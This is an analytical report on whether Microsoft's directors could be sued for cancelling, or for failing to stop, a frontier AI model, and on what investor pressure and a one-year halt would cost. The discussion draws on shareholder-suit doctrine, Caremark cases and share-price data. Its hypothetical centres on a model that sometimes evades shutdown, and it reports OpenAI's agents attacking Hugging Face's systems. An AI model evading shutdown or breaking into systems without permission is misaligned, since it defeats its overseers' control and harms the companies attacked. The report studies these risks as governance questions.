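The two readings differ most over a decision that is expensive, plainly bad for shareholders and free of self-dealing. Elhauge can point to the American Law Institute, a group of lawyers and judges that publishes summaries of the law, which courts often follow. Its 1994 principles allow a corporation to take ethical considerations into account, and to devote a "reasonable amount" of resources to the public welfare, even if shareholders gain nothing. But the cases behind that permission mostly concern charitable gifts, which are small next to a company's profits. Cancelling a frontier model could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and nobody knows whether a court would call that reasonable.

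Strine does not think the present law is good enough for AI. In *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test* (2025), he calls for binding regulation and a mandatory duty to employees, consumers, communities and the environment as well as stockholders. He expects that without firm legal limits, executives who want to behave well will give way when stockholders demand that they keep up with less scrupulous rivals. Elhauge hopes that discretion will leave managers some room to follow their consciences, but Strine doubts they will do so for long under pressure from the stockholders who elect the board.

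### A board cancels its model

Suppose Microsoft finishes a frontier model and its safety team finds that the model sometimes evades shutdown. The board spends three weeks reviewing the finding, hears from outside experts and cancels the model. It announces that the risk of an accident, and of the lawsuits and lost customers that would follow, is too great for the company. The shares fall 8%, or about $294 billion at Microsoft's late-November value of $3.68 trillion, and an angry shareholder hires a lawyer.

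The lawyer would first explain that the claim belongs to Microsoft. The board's decision hurt the company, and the shares fell only because of that harm, so the shareholder has to bring a derivative suit and any damages would go to the company. (A claim that Microsoft had misled investors would be a different kind of case.) The shareholder must also fairly represent the other shareholders, and failing to meet this requirement can end a case early.

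The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington dismissed a suit by the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative advocacy group, over Starbucks's diversity policies (*Order Granting Motions to Dismiss*, 2023). The group owned 56 of about 1.15 billion shares, worth roughly $6,000. Its earlier shareholder proposals had won 1% and 3% of the vote, and in its publications it had called executives who supported such policies "shameless monsters". The judge concluded that the group was suing to advance its own politics. A pension fund that owned a billion dollars of Microsoft stock and had no quarrel with its directors would easily pass the same examination of its stake and motives.

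The fund would next have to ask the board to sue its own members, or explain why asking would be useless. Under Delaware's 2021 test, asking is useless if at least half the directors gained personally from the decision, face a substantial likelihood of liability, or lack independence from someone in either position. Mondaq's *Washington Updates Its Demand Futility Standard* reports that a recent case has brought this test before Washington's courts. On a board of eleven, the fund would need to disqualify six directors. Ten of the candidates on Microsoft's December 2026 ballot are independent, and any who own stock lost money when the price fell, so the fund would find it difficult to portray the cancellation as self-dealing.

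So the fund would probably have to make its request. The board would investigate and refuse, and the suit would then be about the refusal. *Barovic* shows that the fund might get past dismissal if the committee interviewed only the safety team and ignored the engineers who thought the fault could be fixed. Starbucks's board had consulted outside lawyers, managers and subject experts before it refused. The advocacy group did not allege that this process was inadequate, and the judge treated that omission as a second ground for dismissal.

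Even if the fund reached the merits, the business judgment rule would apply again, this time protecting the cancellation itself. The board had read the review, asked whether a limited release or stronger safeguards would be enough, and given a reason tied to the company. A judge wouldn't redo the board's assessment of the risks. Microsoft's public promises would make the decision easier to defend even if they created no legal obligation, because breaking a well-known pledge could itself drive away customers and staff.

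Even a shareholder who wins might get little. If Microsoft's articles contain the usual protection, the directors owe no damages for carelessness. The fund could ask a court to order the model's release, but a judge would be very reluctant to do so against the advice of the people who built it. In *Dodge*, the court ordered Ford's company to pay a dividend but declined to manage its factories.

Officers face slightly more legal risk than directors because Washington's limit on damages covers only a person's conduct as a director. An officer who wants to halt a valuable project would therefore be safer getting the board's approval first.

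### The same board says that it acted for humanity

In a second version of this case, the safety review, the experts and the three weeks are the same, but the board announces: "Releasing this model would have been the best thing for Microsoft and its shareholders. We cancelled it because humanity matters more."

The shareholder must still represent the other shareholders fairly and go to the board first. But on the merits, the directors have lost their best defence, because Washington's standard requires them to believe reasonably that they are serving the corporation's best interests, and they have said that they believed the opposite. The judges in *Shlensky* could imagine a business reason because Wrigley had not ruled one out. In Delaware, a director who intentionally acts for some purpose other than the corporation's good is acting in bad faith, and the protection from damages might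 not cover that. In Washington, the fund would argue that the statement was an admission of intentional misconduct.

The directors could still argue that the statute protects "the corporation" and never equates it with its shareholders, and they could cite the American Law Institute on ethical considerations. A judge might also be reluctant to punish eleven people for preventing a possible catastrophe. The directors could well win, but they would be relying on a sympathetic judge and an unsettled point of law, whereas they would almost certainly have won if they had issued a different press release.

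To some extent the law does punish directors for candour, and a lawyer can reduce the risk by rewriting the announcement to give a business reason. This is roughly why Stout thought that the duty to maximise profit has so little force. But giving a reason that nobody on the board believed would be dishonest, and dishonesty is one of the things that defeats the business judgment rule in Washington. Directors testify under oath and their emails become evidence, so a court could find out.

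In the earlier example, which used invented figures, the company stood to gain $60 billion by going on, against an expected loss of at most $26 billion from a 2% chance of disaster. Directors who accepted those figures could not truthfully say that stopping would make the company richer. In practice, no board will have figures that exact. Directors who distrust a 2% estimate, or who fear the company's ruin more than they value an equal chance of gain, can honestly decide that stopping is prudent. Directors have most of their legal freedom to stop because nobody can measure the risk well, so better measurement of a small but real danger could make stopping harder to defend.

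The board might also say that it acted for its shareholders' interests beyond the value of their shares in the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarises the work of Hart and Zingales, who think companies should serve "shareholder welfare", which includes what their owners care about apart from money. In the same example, shareholders who also owned $5,000 billion of the assets at risk would lose an expected $100 billion on those assets if the company went on. Under *McRitchie*, a Delaware board has no duty to count those losses. Whether it may choose to count them is less clear, but a board that did so would at least not be saying that it was acting against its shareholders.

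### A permission to stop is not a duty to stop

A different board could also spend three weeks on the same safety review, hear from the same experts and conclude that the shutdown problem is manageable, that a rival will release something similar within months and that Microsoft should go ahead. If a worried shareholder sued, the business judgment rule would protect these directors just as it protected the board that cancelled, because they were informed, had no conflict of interest and honestly believed that they were serving the company.

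Constituency statutes would not change this. They allow directors to consider other interests but do not require them to, according to the Washington State House of Representatives analysis. A board with complete legal freedom to protect the public could still release the model. People outside the company whom the release might harm would have no say in the decision, and no claim under this part of the law, because normally only a shareholder can bring a derivative suit. Directors also have a duty of oversight, however, which a board might breach if it ignored the safety review or made sure that it never received one.

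The belief that directors must maximise profit can do more harm than the law. A chief executive who tells colleagues "we'd like to stop, but our shareholders would sue" is usually wrong about how the suit would likely end. Shareholders can punish a board in other ways, such as voting against its members or selling their shares, and the business judgment rule does not protect directors from these.

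## Can directors be sued for failing to stop a dangerous system?

Shareholders can sue directors who let a dangerous project continue, but they usually lose unless the board made no attempt to learn about the danger, or knew about it and did nothing. Such a claim relies on the duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board and not to ignore its warnings. A board that hears a warning, discusses it honestly and lawfully decides to go on has usually met this duty, even if the result is a disaster.

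### How directors become liable

Lawyers also call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 Delaware case about the health-care company Caremark International. The company had paid about $250 million to resolve accusations that it illegally paid doctors to refer patients, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. An older Delaware decision had let directors trust their employees until something made them suspicious. William Allen, the judge who reviewed the settlement of the shareholders' suit, wrote that a board must also try in good faith to make sure it will hear about lawbreaking. But he set a high bar for liability, requiring "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight", as quoted by Mondaq. The settlement he approved brought reforms at the company but no money.

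Delaware's Supreme Court adopted directors' duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Under *Stone*, directors can be liable if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. AmSouth's directors had a compliance program and received reports from it, so the shareholders who sued them lost.

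*Stone* also classified a failure of oversight as disloyalty instead of carelessness. In Delaware, a company's charter can protect directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, as corporate lawyer Patrick Meson explains in a June 2026 article. But shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job.

### Ice cream and aircraft

Few shareholders could prove that. Delaware's courts routinely rejected oversight claims, even after the subprime mortgage crisis, according to the law firm Hunton.

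The first of two important exceptions involved Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products and nearly went bankrupt, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). It also temporarily closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

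The court let the shareholder's claim proceed because Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety and no procedure that required managers to report on it. Managers had received positive listeria tests before the outbreak, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. The directors replied that government inspectors regularly visited the plants. This defense failed because, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains, a company can comply with inspections while its board has no system of its own for monitoring safety. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food, so the directors could not let managers decide what to tell the board about it.

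Boeing's shareholders used both routes to liability. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to Meson, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports, and failed to act after the first crash. The plaintiffs accused the board of concentrating on rapid production, according to JD Supra. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, refused to dismiss the case. The defendants later agreed to settle for $237.5 million.

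In both rulings, the judges decided only that the shareholders' allegations, if true, could support a claim. They did not find that the directors had broken their duty. Another 2019 case shows how easily a board can avoid even such a ruling. A shareholder of the retailer J.C. Penney sued over misleading price comparisons in its advertising. The board's audit committee was responsible for legal compliance, and both the committee and the board had reviewed the settlement of an earlier lawsuit about the same practice. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Director Oversight Obligation* (2019), this was enough to defeat the claim that the directors had made no effort.

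### A bad bet and a broken law

Oversight claims have worked best when a company broke a law or neglected a safety rule, and they seldom work when it took a risk that turned out badly. Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and its shareholders argued that the directors had ignored many warnings about the housing market. A Delaware judge dismissed most of that case in 2009, including the oversight claim. He reasoned that the duty of oversight exists to catch fraud and lawbreaking, and that using it to punish bad investments would let courts second-guess decisions that the business judgment rule protects.

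The 2022 case about SolarWinds, a software company, is closer to AI. Hackers hid malicious code in an update that SolarWinds sent to its customers, who included government agencies. A board committee had received a briefing on cybersecurity but apparently never passed it on to the full board. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company, but he dismissed the claim because SolarWinds had not broken any law that required particular defences and the board did have a reporting system, though a poor one.

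The judge in the SolarWinds case left open the possibility that a purely commercial risk could support a claim in some "extreme hypothetical". The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* suggests that an AI disaster might qualify. Under its interpretation of the case, a court would consider how heavily the company relied on the technology, how widespread the risk was, and whether non-binding industry rules pointed to a duty to act. Frontier AI would score highly on all three. But the SolarWinds shareholders lost, and directors should not expect a judge to be eager to find the first extreme case.

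Directors face a much greater risk of liability if the danger involves a breach of law. In April 2010 an explosion at a West Virginia coal mine owned by Massey Energy killed 29 miners. Massey had a long record of safety violations, and shareholders alleged that its leaders had put profit ahead of compliance. Leo Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, wrote in 2011 that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors may not choose to break the law even if they honestly believe it will make the company richer. Strine thought the shareholders' claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss, but he declined to block the sale of Massey to another coal company, which would take over the right to sue.

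In the earlier example of a stop pledge, a company stood to gain $60 billion by continuing with a risky system. Suppose a statute required it to stop and set a $1 million fine for disobeying. A company that counted only money would continue and pay the fine. Under the Massey rule, however, its directors may not treat the fine as the price of continuing, and they would be acting in bad faith if they knowingly did so. A weak statute can therefore strengthen a suit against directors far more than one would expect from its penalties.

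### Meta's broken privacy order

Meta's directors faced a lawsuit over a promise the company made to a regulator. In 2012 Facebook, which later renamed itself Meta, agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to get users' permission before sharing their data. In 2018 the public learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of users. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the agreement, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025).

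Shareholders had already sued in 2018, alleging that Zuckerberg and other directors had failed to make the company obey the 2012 order. They also alleged that the board overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The trial began on 16 July 2025. It was the first trial of a Caremark claim, 29 years after the original case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to appear.

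The directors agreed to settle for $190 million, and the court approved the settlement in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that insurers are paying and that the shareholders had originally sought at least $7 billion. The money goes to Meta, less up to 30% for the shareholders' lawyers, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*. If the lawyers received the full 30%, Meta would get $133 million, less than 3% of its fine. Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement* says Meta must also strengthen its privacy oversight and whistleblower protections.

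The Facebook derivative suit is the nearest precedent for suing a technology company's board over a broken undertaking. It got as far as it did partly because the undertaking was a legal order. The FTC punished Facebook for breaking it, which gave the shareholders a clear violation and a $5 billion loss to sue over. A company's own pledge to stop a dangerous system, which it can rewrite next year, provides neither. The settlement also left the directors' liability undecided. Analysis Group's *Facebook Inc. Derivative Litigation*, written by consultants the directors had hired, describes expert evidence on how well Facebook's privacy practices fitted its business model, so the defence evidently did not concede that the board had neglected the order.

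### Does the duty cover frontier AI?

Three lawyers, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), reported in May that no Delaware court had yet ruled on a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Even a lawsuit filed right after the attack would probably take years to produce an important decision. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in the Blue Bell case four years after the outbreak, and Zurn's opinion in the Boeing case came nearly three years after the first crash.

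For now, lawyers have to argue from older cases. Meson thinks the duty already applies when AI affects a risk central to the company's business, and that directors need not understand how a language model works if they make a good-faith effort to supervise its use. He is mainly discussing companies that buy or adapt AI, but the argument is stronger for those that build it. It would look weak for Microsoft to argue that no single model is mission critical, even though, unlike Blue Bell with its ice cream, it sells many things besides AI. The Safra Center cites cases in which the risk belonged to one important operation of a larger business, and Microsoft's executives constantly tell investors how much AI matters to the company.

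A claim that Microsoft's board has no reporting system for AI danger would still probably fail. The company has a written safety framework, executives responsible for it and general supervision by the board. Mondaq warns that AI law sets no minimum standard that would assure directors they had done enough, but *Stone* and the J.C. Penney case suggest a court would not demand much. The shareholder would have to show that the directors knew of a warning and consciously ignored it.

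The table applies the older cases to some possible warnings. No court has tested these answers.

| What happens | How strong a warning is it for Microsoft's directors? |
|---|---|
| Another developer's test agents break into a real company's systems | Weak alone, because the failure occurred elsewhere, but the directors can no longer call the danger imaginary |
| Microsoft's own model does this, and only its engineers know | Weak against directors, who did not know; stronger against an officer who hid it |
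| The board receives a report of the incident and takes no action | Strong, especially if the model's conduct may have broken the law |
| The board receives the report, orders new safeguards and continues | Weak, because a poor response is different from bad faith |
| The safeguards fail, the model does it again and the board changes nothing | Stronger than after the first incident, as with Boeing's failure to act between its crashes |

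A plaintiff's lawyer would quote Suleyman's remark that the Hugging Face attack was a warning shot, but would still have to prove that the directors knew of a similar problem at Microsoft. It is also unclear whether such an attack would break the law if no one instructed the agent to carry it out, because American law punishes people who intentionally access computers without permission. A company that kept running the same agent after one break-in would find it harder to claim that it was surprised by a second.

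Since liability depends on what directors knew, executives might be tempted to keep alarming results from them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance procedures. The McDonald's case of 2023 partly addresses this problem. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. He argued that officers have no duty of oversight comparable to the directors', according to the opinion on the Delaware Courts site. The judge disagreed and held that officers must deal with red flags in their own area or report them upward. An AI safety chief who hid a test result could therefore be liable even if the board was not.

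Microsoft's incorporation in Washington adds another difficulty, because the state's statute letting a charter limit directors' liability for damages has no general exception for disloyalty. If Microsoft's charter gives its directors the full protection available, a shareholder seeking damages would have to show that the board's neglect falls under a narrower exception, most likely intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. Consciously ignoring a known danger might count as intentional misconduct, but a Washington judge would have to decide that.

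### Can a shareholder use the pledge as evidence?

A written stop pledge somewhat helps a shareholder who sues. After publishing a policy that covers loss of control, Microsoft could hardly argue that the risk was too remote for its board to consider. If the policy promised a pause after a particular test result, and the directors saw that result and did not discuss pausing, their silence would look much more like bad faith.

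Meson argues that voluntary AI standards can acquire legal force, as do Kierans and colleagues. Both point in particular to the risk management framework published by NIST, the American standards agency. Kierans and colleagues rely on negligence law, where courts ask what a reasonable company would have done. They cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner liable for not having a working radio, although most tugs lacked one. But negligence mainly exposes the company to claims from people it injures. A director can fall short of a reasonable standard without acting in bad faith, so giving these standards legal force would raise the company's expected losses more than the directors'.

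Microsoft's framework also gives its directors evidence that they had an oversight system, as J.C. Penney's audit committee did for that company's directors. Because Microsoft has set no threshold for loss of control, no particular test result would prove that the directors had ignored their own rule. A precise pledge would give plaintiffs better evidence, so a cautious company lawyer has a reason to keep the wording vague or leave the pledge out.

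A statute could remove much of this difficulty. California now requires large AI developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a director who knowingly let the company ignore its framework could face a Massey claim as well as a complaint about a broken promise. But the framework would have to require the company to stop, and Microsoft's lets the company judge when its safeguards are inadequate.

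### How much does the threat of a lawsuit favour stopping?

Only the few directors who never ask about a danger, or who ignore the answer, risk liability under the duty of oversight. The duty probably does some good by making boards ask, because a board cannot stop a danger it never hears about. After the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, a director has a personal reason to want a safety committee, regular reports and minutes that record the discussion.

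But the payments are tiny compared with the profits from frontier AI. If the example company's 2% chance of disaster always led to a settlement as large as Boeing's, the expected cost would be 2% of $237.5 million, or $4.75 million, against $60 billion in profit. The directors would seldom pay the settlement themselves. Their insurance policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a court has finally ruled that it occurred, so defendants have a strong reason to settle before a verdict, while the insurer will still pay. Directors also dislike giving sworn testimony about a disaster, and the Meta case involved questioning 27 witnesses before trial, but this is a mild deterrent for someone deciding whether to give up billions of dollars.

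The derivative suit against Boeing's directors compensated Boeing, and the families of the crash victims had to bring their own claims. In an oversight case, harm to outsiders matters only to the extent that it cost the company money.

These lawsuits also come late. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of cases that followed a "corporate trauma", such as a fatal crash or a contaminated product. If a board ignores a warning and the model causes no harm, the company has usually suffered no loss for which a shareholder could recover damages. The shareholder's case would be strongest after the system had already caused the harm the pledge was meant to prevent.

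## How do investors' expectations of AI spending weigh on a decision to stop?

Investors can press Microsoft without suing, mainly through its share price, which affects the wealth of the people who would decide on a halt. But they would not necessarily punish a halt. Since late 2025 they have repeatedly sold technology shares because companies were spending too much on AI. A one-year halt to Microsoft's own frontier models would also probably cost much less than a tenth of its market value, the loss assumed in the earlier example.

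### Pressure without a lawsuit

A fall in Microsoft's share price does not reduce the cash it holds. It would matter more to a company that had to sell new shares to keep going. Microsoft's operations generated $182.9 billion in cash in the year to June 2026, and it spent $22.3 billion buying its own shares.

The share price matters because so many people at Microsoft own stock. A 10% fall would cost Nadella about $24 million on paper, and other executives also receive part of their pay in shares. Stock awards for all employees cost Microsoft $12.4 billion in its 2026 financial year. When the price drops, those awards lose value and a rival's job offer looks better. This is probably the strongest way investors' expectations influence a decision to stop, because it takes effect within hours and affects engineers as well as the board. The risk of losing staff doesn't always favour continuing,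 since some researchers might leave a company that broke a safety pledge.

Analysts at banks and brokerages forecast a company's profits, and the company publishes its own forecasts, called guidance. *Microsoft-Aktie dreht dennoch ins Minus*, a German market report from 29 October, says 68 of the 72 analysts surveyed by Bloomberg recommended buying Microsoft. Their average price target was almost $625, when the shares traded at about $533. Such optimism assumes years of growth from AI. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, gives investors new guidance every quarter, so if a decision to stop changed that guidance, she would have to explain it within about three months. Analysts cannot vote her out, but executives dislike missing a forecast, and a miss can quickly move the share price.

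Activist funds buy a stake in a company and campaign for changes. Even 1% of Microsoft would cost about $37 billion, but that only partly protects the company, because an activist needs other shareholders' votes more than it needs shares of its own. It could win the votes of impatient index funds, for example. In 2013 the fund ValueAct owned less than 1% of Microsoft when the company agreed to offer it a board seat. Steve Ballmer, then chief executive, had announced his retirement a week earlier, although other investors were unhappy with him too. Activists with small stakes have also campaigned at BP, Danone and Etsy.

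Without such a campaign, director elections give shareholders little influence, and they work slowly. Shareholders who disliked a halt in January would have to wait most of a year to vote against anyone. According to *Microsoft Aktie*, the four shareholder resolutions on the December 2026 ballot concern climate disclosures, human rights checks, data work in conflict regions and the separation of Nadella's two posts. None concerns how much the company spends on AI. A hostile takeover is even less of a threat, because hardly anyone could afford one.

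Lenders have begun to matter more across the industry. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reported in October that the cost of insuring Meta's debt against default had reached a record, while Microsoft's was the lowest among the largest technology companies. Microsoft was nevertheless preparing its first bond sale since 2017, and Bloomberg expected it to raise at least $25 billion. Zuckerberg's voting control lets him ignore Meta's other shareholders at an election, but it gives him no such control over its lenders.

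### What Microsoft earns and spends

Microsoft (2026) reported revenue of $331.8 billion for the financial year that ended in June 2026, up 18% from the year before. Operating income was $155.2 billion. Net income was $133.7 billion, or $128.8 billion without gains on its investment in OpenAI.

Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Microsoft's annual report shows $115.9 billion in cash payments for property and equipment, 80% more than a year earlier and equal to about 35% of revenue. Microsoft also counts some long leases as capex, which brings the total to more than $145 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*.

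On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) told investors to expect about $175 billion of capex in calendar 2026. This forecast was lowered by an accounting change. Microsoft now assumes that its buildings will last 25 years instead of 15, which moves many future leases out of the capex total without cancelling any data centres. ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% To USD 92.3 Bn* (2026) reports that in October Hood cut the forecast to about $170 billion, partly because of late deliveries, and predicted capex of more than $50 billion in the December quarter. She also forecast quarterly revenue of $96 billion to $97.1 billion and said that customers still wanted more computing power than Microsoft could supply.

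An analyst asked on the July call what would happen if the industry had built too much. Hood answered that most of the money goes on processors, which Microsoft can order fairly late, so it could "just slow down" if demand changed. That suggests a halt need not leave the company with many idle machines. But Microsoft's annual report lists $194.1 billion of purchase commitments, mainly for data centres, of which $169 billion falls due by June 2027. Some of these are take-or-pay contracts, under which Microsoft owes the money whether or not it uses what it ordered.

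### Investors also punish spending

If investors simply wanted as much AI as possible, announcements of higher spending would raise share prices. Often they have done the opposite.

| Date | Company | Share-price move | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Meta | Down 11% | It raised its 2025 spending forecast and warned of faster growth in 2026 |
| 29 January 2026 | Microsoft | Down 10% | Record quarterly spending and slightly slower growth at Azure, its cloud business |
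| 29 July 2026 | Microsoft | Up 8% after hours | Revenue and profit above analysts' forecasts |
| Late October 2026 | Alphabet | Down 8% after hours | A jump in spending, which left it with negative free cash flow |
| 28 October 2026 | Microsoft | Up 2.6% after hours | Azure growth of 48% and lower spending than forecast |

The January fall erased roughly $357 billion of Microsoft's value in one day. Nadella remained chairman and CEO, and the company kept raising its spending. This is some evidence that Microsoft's leaders can withstand a large market loss when they believe in what they are doing. But they were defending growth, which most of their shareholders also want, and shareholders might be less patient with a halt.

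Fortune (2026) reported that, before the July results, technology shares had been falling for days on fears that AI spending would not pay off quickly enough. Microsoft's shares then rose 8% in after-hours trading, according to Quartz (2026), even though the company had just forecast another increase in annual spending. Profits had beaten expectations, helped by a $3.2 billion gain on Microsoft's stake in Anthropic, and Azure had grown 43% in the quarter.

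Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on property and equipment. CNA reported that Microsoft had $18.6 billion of it in the quarter to September, about $10 billion more than analysts expected, while Alphabet's was negative $9.07 billion even though its cloud sales had doubled. Microsoft's shares rose in after-hours trading but were down about 1.5% by the next day, which *Microsoft-Aktie dreht dennoch ins Minus* blamed partly on the planned bond sale. After-hours prices come from relatively few trades and can easily reverse.

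In these cases investors seem to have rewarded spending that brought in money and punished spending that had not yet done so. That could help a board that wanted to stop early. If Microsoft declined to begin a very expensive training run because it did not know how to control the resulting model, it could tell shareholders that it had also saved them money.

A company is more likely to have to honor a pledge to stop after it has paid to train a model, because engineers usually discover only then that the model evades shutdown. Cancelling the model leaves the company with the cost but without the revenue that was supposed to justify it, which is what investors have been punishing. Investors would therefore give more support to a board that set its limits before training than to one that waited for an alarming test result.

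### The sell-off of 14 September 2026

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow the development of more powerful AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI stocks at risk?*, the technology investor Jason Calacanis said AI shares could fall more than 10% on Monday, while the analyst Dan Ives expected some weakness and then a quick rebound.

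Chipmakers fell on Monday, though by less than Calacanis had feared. Nvidia lost 3%, AMD 4% and Intel 6%, while the Japanese group SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 11%, according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. One large fund of chip shares dropped 5.3%, but the S&P 500 index of large American companies ended only 0.5% lower, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*.

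Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta rose because, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), investors were starting to distinguish companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026) described the same split on Monday morning. Amazon, however, was down more than 2% at one point in the day, according to Mint's *US market crash*. Roytburg's explanation does not easily account for that fall, because Amazon also spends enormous sums on data centres and could also save by building fewer.

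Another possible explanation for Microsoft's rise is that investors had feared AI would compete with ordinary software. ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026) reports that the software companies Intuit and Autodesk were up 5.6% and 4.4% on Monday morning, after falling sharply earlier in the year over fears that AI-powered rivals would take their customers. Microsoft also sells a lot of software, and a slower AI industry might give it more time to adapt Office, regardless of how much it saved on data centres.

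A share price moves when investors change their minds about how likely an event is or how much it would matter, and one day's move cannot separate the two. If investors thought a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 30%, and Amodei's essay made them think it 10 percentage points more likely, the shares should fall 3%. The shares should also fall 3% if investors thought a slowdown would cut their value by 60% and the essay made it seem only 5 points more likely. So the fall on 14 September does not show how badly a slowdown would hurt Nvidia, let alone Microsoft.

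Other news also moved prices that day. Altman had ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, which hurt SoftBank directly. Reuters pointed to high bond yields, which make borrowing for AI projects more expensive (*Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development*, Business Standard, 2026). Traders put the chance of an American interest-rate rise that week at about 92%, and oil had jumped after an attack on a Saudi pipeline. An economist would isolate the essay's effect by comparing each share's move with its usual response to the market and to interest rates. Even then, the result could easily be due to chance, because the sample is a single day.

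The September prices are evidence against the claim that investors would sell any company whose industry talked about slowing down. Microsoft's shares went up even though its executives had joined the calls for caution and the company published its draft code of conduct for AI models that same Monday. But investors were pricing a slowdown that all the leading developers might share. Microsoft would be in a worse position if it stopped alone, because its rivals could use the time to take its customers. The prices contain almost no information about that case.

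The following weeks did not provide a clean test either. By late October, investors were worrying mainly about cash flow and the cost of debt, CNA reported, and Microsoft's shares were about 9% higher than at the start of the year. Microsoft had spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter, less than the $50 billion it had forecast, but Jonathan Neilson, its head of investor relations, attributed the shortfall to late deliveries by outside suppliers and said that the company's plans had not changed.

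### What would a one-year halt cost Microsoft?

Microsoft has never published an estimate of G, the forgone profit in the credibility condition, so any figure depends on assumptions. An estimate is still useful because Microsoft could lose the use of its own new models and remain one of the world's largest sellers of AI.

Microsoft's cloud catalogue has more than 11,000 models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nadella told investors in July that Microsoft was building its products so that "every model is substitutable". He cited July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason not to depend on a single model, since a customer might need one model to repair damage that another had caused. He was arguing for resilience, but substitutability also means Microsoft would have replacements if it withdrew a model of its own.

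The calculation makes these assumptions:

- For twelve months Microsoft trains and releases no new frontier models. It keeps selling its existing models and other developers' new ones, and rivals do not pause.
- AI products bring in $80 billion of revenue during that year. In an April filing, Microsoft (2026) put its AI business at an annual rate of $37 billion, up 123%, and another year at that pace would take it to about $82 billion.
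- Some customers leave because Microsoft's own models fall behind. Each lost dollar of revenue costs 66 cents of gross profit, which was Microsoft's cloud margin in the 2026 financial year.
- Microsoft pays more to run other developers' models for some tasks that its own new models would have done cheaply.
- Computers that would have trained new models go to paying customers instead. This is plausible while demand exceeds supply.
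- Lost customers and higher model costs do not disappear when the halt ends. They continue at 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their first-year size over the next four years, which adds up to another two years' worth.
- Tax takes 20%, and a dollar lost later counts the same as a dollar lost now.

The share of revenue lost, the extra model costs and the value of the freed computers are guesses, so the table uses three sets of them.

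| Amounts in $ billion | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI revenue lost | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Gross profit lost in the first year | 1.1 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| Extra cost of other developers' models | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Earnings from freed computers | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Loss in the first year | A gain of 0.9 | 2.6 | 20.6 |
| Losses over the next four years | 4.1 | 9.3 | 41.1 |
| Total after tax (G) | 2.5 | 9.5 | 49.3 |

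The middle estimate of $9.5 billion is about 7% of Microsoft's annual profit and 0.3% of its market value. In the low case, Microsoft would earn more during the halt because it would rent out the computers immediately and lose most of the customers later.

One objection to the 5% figure is that Microsoft needs its own models. Nadella says they are much cheaper to run. One voice model cut processor costs by 89% in a business product, and an image model cut them by up to 84% in PowerPoint. Microsoft would keep those models during a halt, but it would lose whatever savings the next generation might bring. It would also have less bargaining power with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both its suppliers and its competitors. Microsoft warns in its annual report that changes in its access to other companies' technology could make its AI products less competitive. If either supplier raised its prices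 because Microsoft had no alternative, the high case would be more realistic.

Microsoft's pause clause also has no end date, since the company would wait until it had adequate safeguards. A five-year pause could cost far more than five times as much as a one-year pause, because customers might build their businesses around a competitor and never return.

### Putting the estimate into the credibility condition

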